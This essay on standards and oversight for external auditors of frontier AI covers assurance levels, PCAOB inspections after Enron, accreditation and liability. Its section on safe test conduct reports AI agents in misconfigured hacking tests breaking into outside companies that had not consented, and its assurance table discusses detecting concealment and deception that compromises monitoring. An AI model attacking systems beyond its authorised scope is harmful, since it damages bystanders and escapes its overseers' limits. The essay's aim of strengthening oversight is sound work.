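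Financial auditors have a firmer rule about missing evidence. If a client withholds something important, the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, such as when the company changes a safety filter. Kalkar and colleagues add that every public statement should specify which version and use of the system the assessor examined.

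### Safe conduct of tests

In 2026, AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. Misconfigured tests, some of them run by the security firm Irregular, let Anthropic's models break into three outside companies that had not agreed to take part in any test.

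None of AEF-1's five headings is about protecting bystanders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests session limits, activity logs and incident-response procedures to protect a developer's secrets from the assessor. Similar precautions could protect bystanders from the model.

Rare failures matter because assessors run many tests. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a real system, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent runs will do so. A standard should require a technical barrier that holds even when the model ignores its instructions, and someone other than the person who built the test should check the barrier.

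An outside test also divides responsibility between the developer, who supplies the model, often with its safeguards off, and the assessor, who may design or run the test. If each assumes the other has checked the barrier, perhaps neither has. The contract should name one person who must approve the start of the test and another who can stop it at any time. Penetration testers already work from written permission that lists the systems they may attack.

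Anthropic didn't discover its models' break-ins for months, so assessors should also check their logs within days and tell any victims as soon as they know. The developer should compensate the victims first, then recover the money from the assessor if the assessor was careless. Otherwise, small assessors might avoid dangerous tests, or run them without being able to pay for the damage.

### The four assurance levels

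An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues give several examples. An auditor may test the company's safest model while a riskier one runs internally, or test a system whose filters later change. Components that are each safe may be dangerous when combined. Strong protections on a public product also do little good if a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected server.

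Their four AI Assurance Levels tell readers how many such errors an audit can rule out.

| Level | Duration and evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface, a few internal documents, company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; staff ignoring written policy; concealment | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
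| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; test logs, decision records, interviews, model without safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, relevant staff, safety-related messages and computing records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring; collusion among several parties | The auditor saw all major training runs and found none that the company had hidden |
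| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks built into hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Tamper-evident records confirm compliance even if the company tried to cheat |

Suppose a developer claims it followed its release rule for a new model. Under the rule, the final version must pass a set of biology tests, and a safety officer must then approve the release.

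At AAL-1, the auditor reads the company's written statement that it followed the rule, asks a few senior people how approval works, and runs some biology tests. These steps could reveal a model that easily fails, or an approval form dated before the tests. But the auditor mostly relies on the company's account of what it tested and when, so the auditor can conclude only that nothing it saw contradicted the claim.

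At AAL-2, the auditor also gets the test logs and the records of the decision, and interviews the people who ran the tests. The auditor repeats some tests and compares statistical patterns in the models' answers to check that the released version is the one the company tested. The auditor might find that the model failed twice before it passed, or that the officer approved it without seeing the results. The auditor could then state whether the company followed the rule for this release.

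Even AAL-2 relies on samples. If staff mishandled 4 of 40 tests and the auditor checks 10 at random, the sample has a 30% chance of missing all four. Random sampling also wouldn't find a failed test that managers kept out of the logs.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that companies could have AAL-1 audits immediately, and they expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were very unsure. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic had some features of an AAL-2 audit, but METR mainly examined the company's pace of progress rather than its safety practices.

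These labels could create a new expectations gap. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit at all, yet a company could advertise that it had "passed a frontier AI audit". Every public mention of an audit should therefore state its level and what an audit at that level can't detect.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

American accountants had standards long before anyone from outside the profession regularly inspected their work. Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

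Those fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a limit on income from one client would not have stopped the firm from working for Enron. But Enron was an extremely important client for the Houston office and the partner in charge. AI audit firms should therefore look at how much each team, and not only the whole firm, depends on a developer.

At the time of Enron's bankruptcy, large accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen, Enron's auditor, became public within weeks of the bankruptcy. AI assessors who only review one another could make the same mistake, especially if they share donors and former employers.

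A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002 for destroying documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and made lead partners rotate after five years. It required a committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees.

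The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least once every three years. Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits but select some at random. They read the auditor's files and question the team, and the PCAOB then publishes the main deficiencies. It keeps criticism of a firm's internal quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

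### Did inspections improve audits?

The effect of inspections is hard to separate from that of the Act's other reforms. Lamoreaux (2016) addressed this by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, since some countries let the PCAOB inspect their auditors and others refused. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

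Countries that allow inspections may differ from others in ways that changed over the same period. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful, and it fits with the effect of back-checks in Gujarat.

PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence in 46% of the financial audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors choose risky ones, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were false. But the rates are still very high for a profession that had been under inspection for two decades.

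Some auditors also cheated the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG staff then improved the files for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. In 2024, the SEC shut down the accounting practice of another firm, BF Borgers, after accusing it of faking records of its work and of failures that affected more than 1,500 filings.

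An overseer of AI auditors would be at least as exposed to this kind of leak, because the same small group of specialists could work for developers, auditors and the overseer. Its inspectors should have their own cooling-off period, and it should wait until the audit files are final before telling auditors which audits it will examine.

### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) had already drawn on the PCAOB in proposing to vet evaluators and set standards for their conduct. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one body accredit and fund evaluators.

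Kalkar and colleagues explain how inspections might work. The overseer would examine a random sample of assessments, plus any that had high stakes or drew credible complaints. It could accept the work, demand corrections or find it seriously deficient. An assessor that drew an unsupported conclusion would have to pay for further analysis or tests. An assessor with serious or repeated failures could not take on new work while the overseer reviewed its status.

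These intermediate penalties matter because AI has so few auditors. If only two firms can test for a particular danger, closing one would leave a monopoly, so a threat to do so isn't very believable. American regulators have faced a similar problem since Andersen's collapse, which left four firms to audit nearly all of the largest companies.

Kalkar and colleagues don't want the overseer to conduct evaluations itself, since it might then have to judge its own work. They would send contested findings to a separate panel of assessors. That panel could also repeat a random sample of tests. An auditor's files can show that it followed its procedure, but finding out whether the procedure missed something requires another test. Developers would have to keep a copy of every model version an auditor tested and let the panel use it.

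Accreditation is narrower than inspection because it shows that a firm has suitable staff and procedures, much as CREST accreditation does for penetration testers, but not that any particular audit was right. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements that accreditation bodies can check certifiers against. No equivalent standard exists yet for auditors who judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

### Signatures and liability

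An accredited firm can still publish a report so vague that nobody can be held responsible for it. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to disclose which partner led each audit of a listed company. An AI audit should likewise name the lead auditor, who would sign a single conclusion and take responsibility for subcontractors' work. Specialists who disagree could sign a separate statement.

Investors can sue a financial auditor over false accounts in some documents that companies use to sell shares, although the auditor can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. AI assessors may face the opposite incentive, because a contract can make them pay for leaking a developer's secrets, but someone harmed by a model would probably struggle to win damages from an assessor that had missed the danger.

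Full liability could drive good auditors away. Suppose a firm charges $1 million for an audit and has a 1% chance of owing $200 million in damages. Its expected loss is $2 million, twice the fee. If the law capped damages at ten times the fee, the expected loss would fall to $100,000, which the firm could probably insure against. The cap should not protect auditors who knowingly sign a false conclusion.

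Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Someone has to keep those practices up to date, or an auditor could avoid liability by correctly running an obsolete test.

### Would standards freeze bad tests and shut out small assessors?

Researchers have good reason to fear that regulators will adopt standards too early. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a law specified today's tests, developers could train models to pass them, and auditors would have little reason to invent better ones.

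This is a strong argument against a fixed list of tests but a weak one against standards for auditors' conduct. An auditor can disclose job offers, record the model version and keep an agent away from real companies without any scientific breakthrough. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an overseer can already verify and add requirements for methods as researchers validate them. Any required test should also expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works.

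The concern about small assessors is partly financial. Accreditation that cost $200,000 a year would take 2% of a $10 million budget but 40% of a $500,000 one. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Their exit seems to have improved audits. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a warning about possible failure from the next auditor.

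AI may be different because some of the best specialists work in small groups. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small assessor use detailed protocols and declarations of interests instead of a compliance department. They would also let several assessors work together under one accountable lead. An overseer could also pay for shared training and secure computers.

Small assessors should not get easier rules on conflicts of interest or safe testing, though. A three-person team can let an agent attack a real company just as easily as a large firm can.
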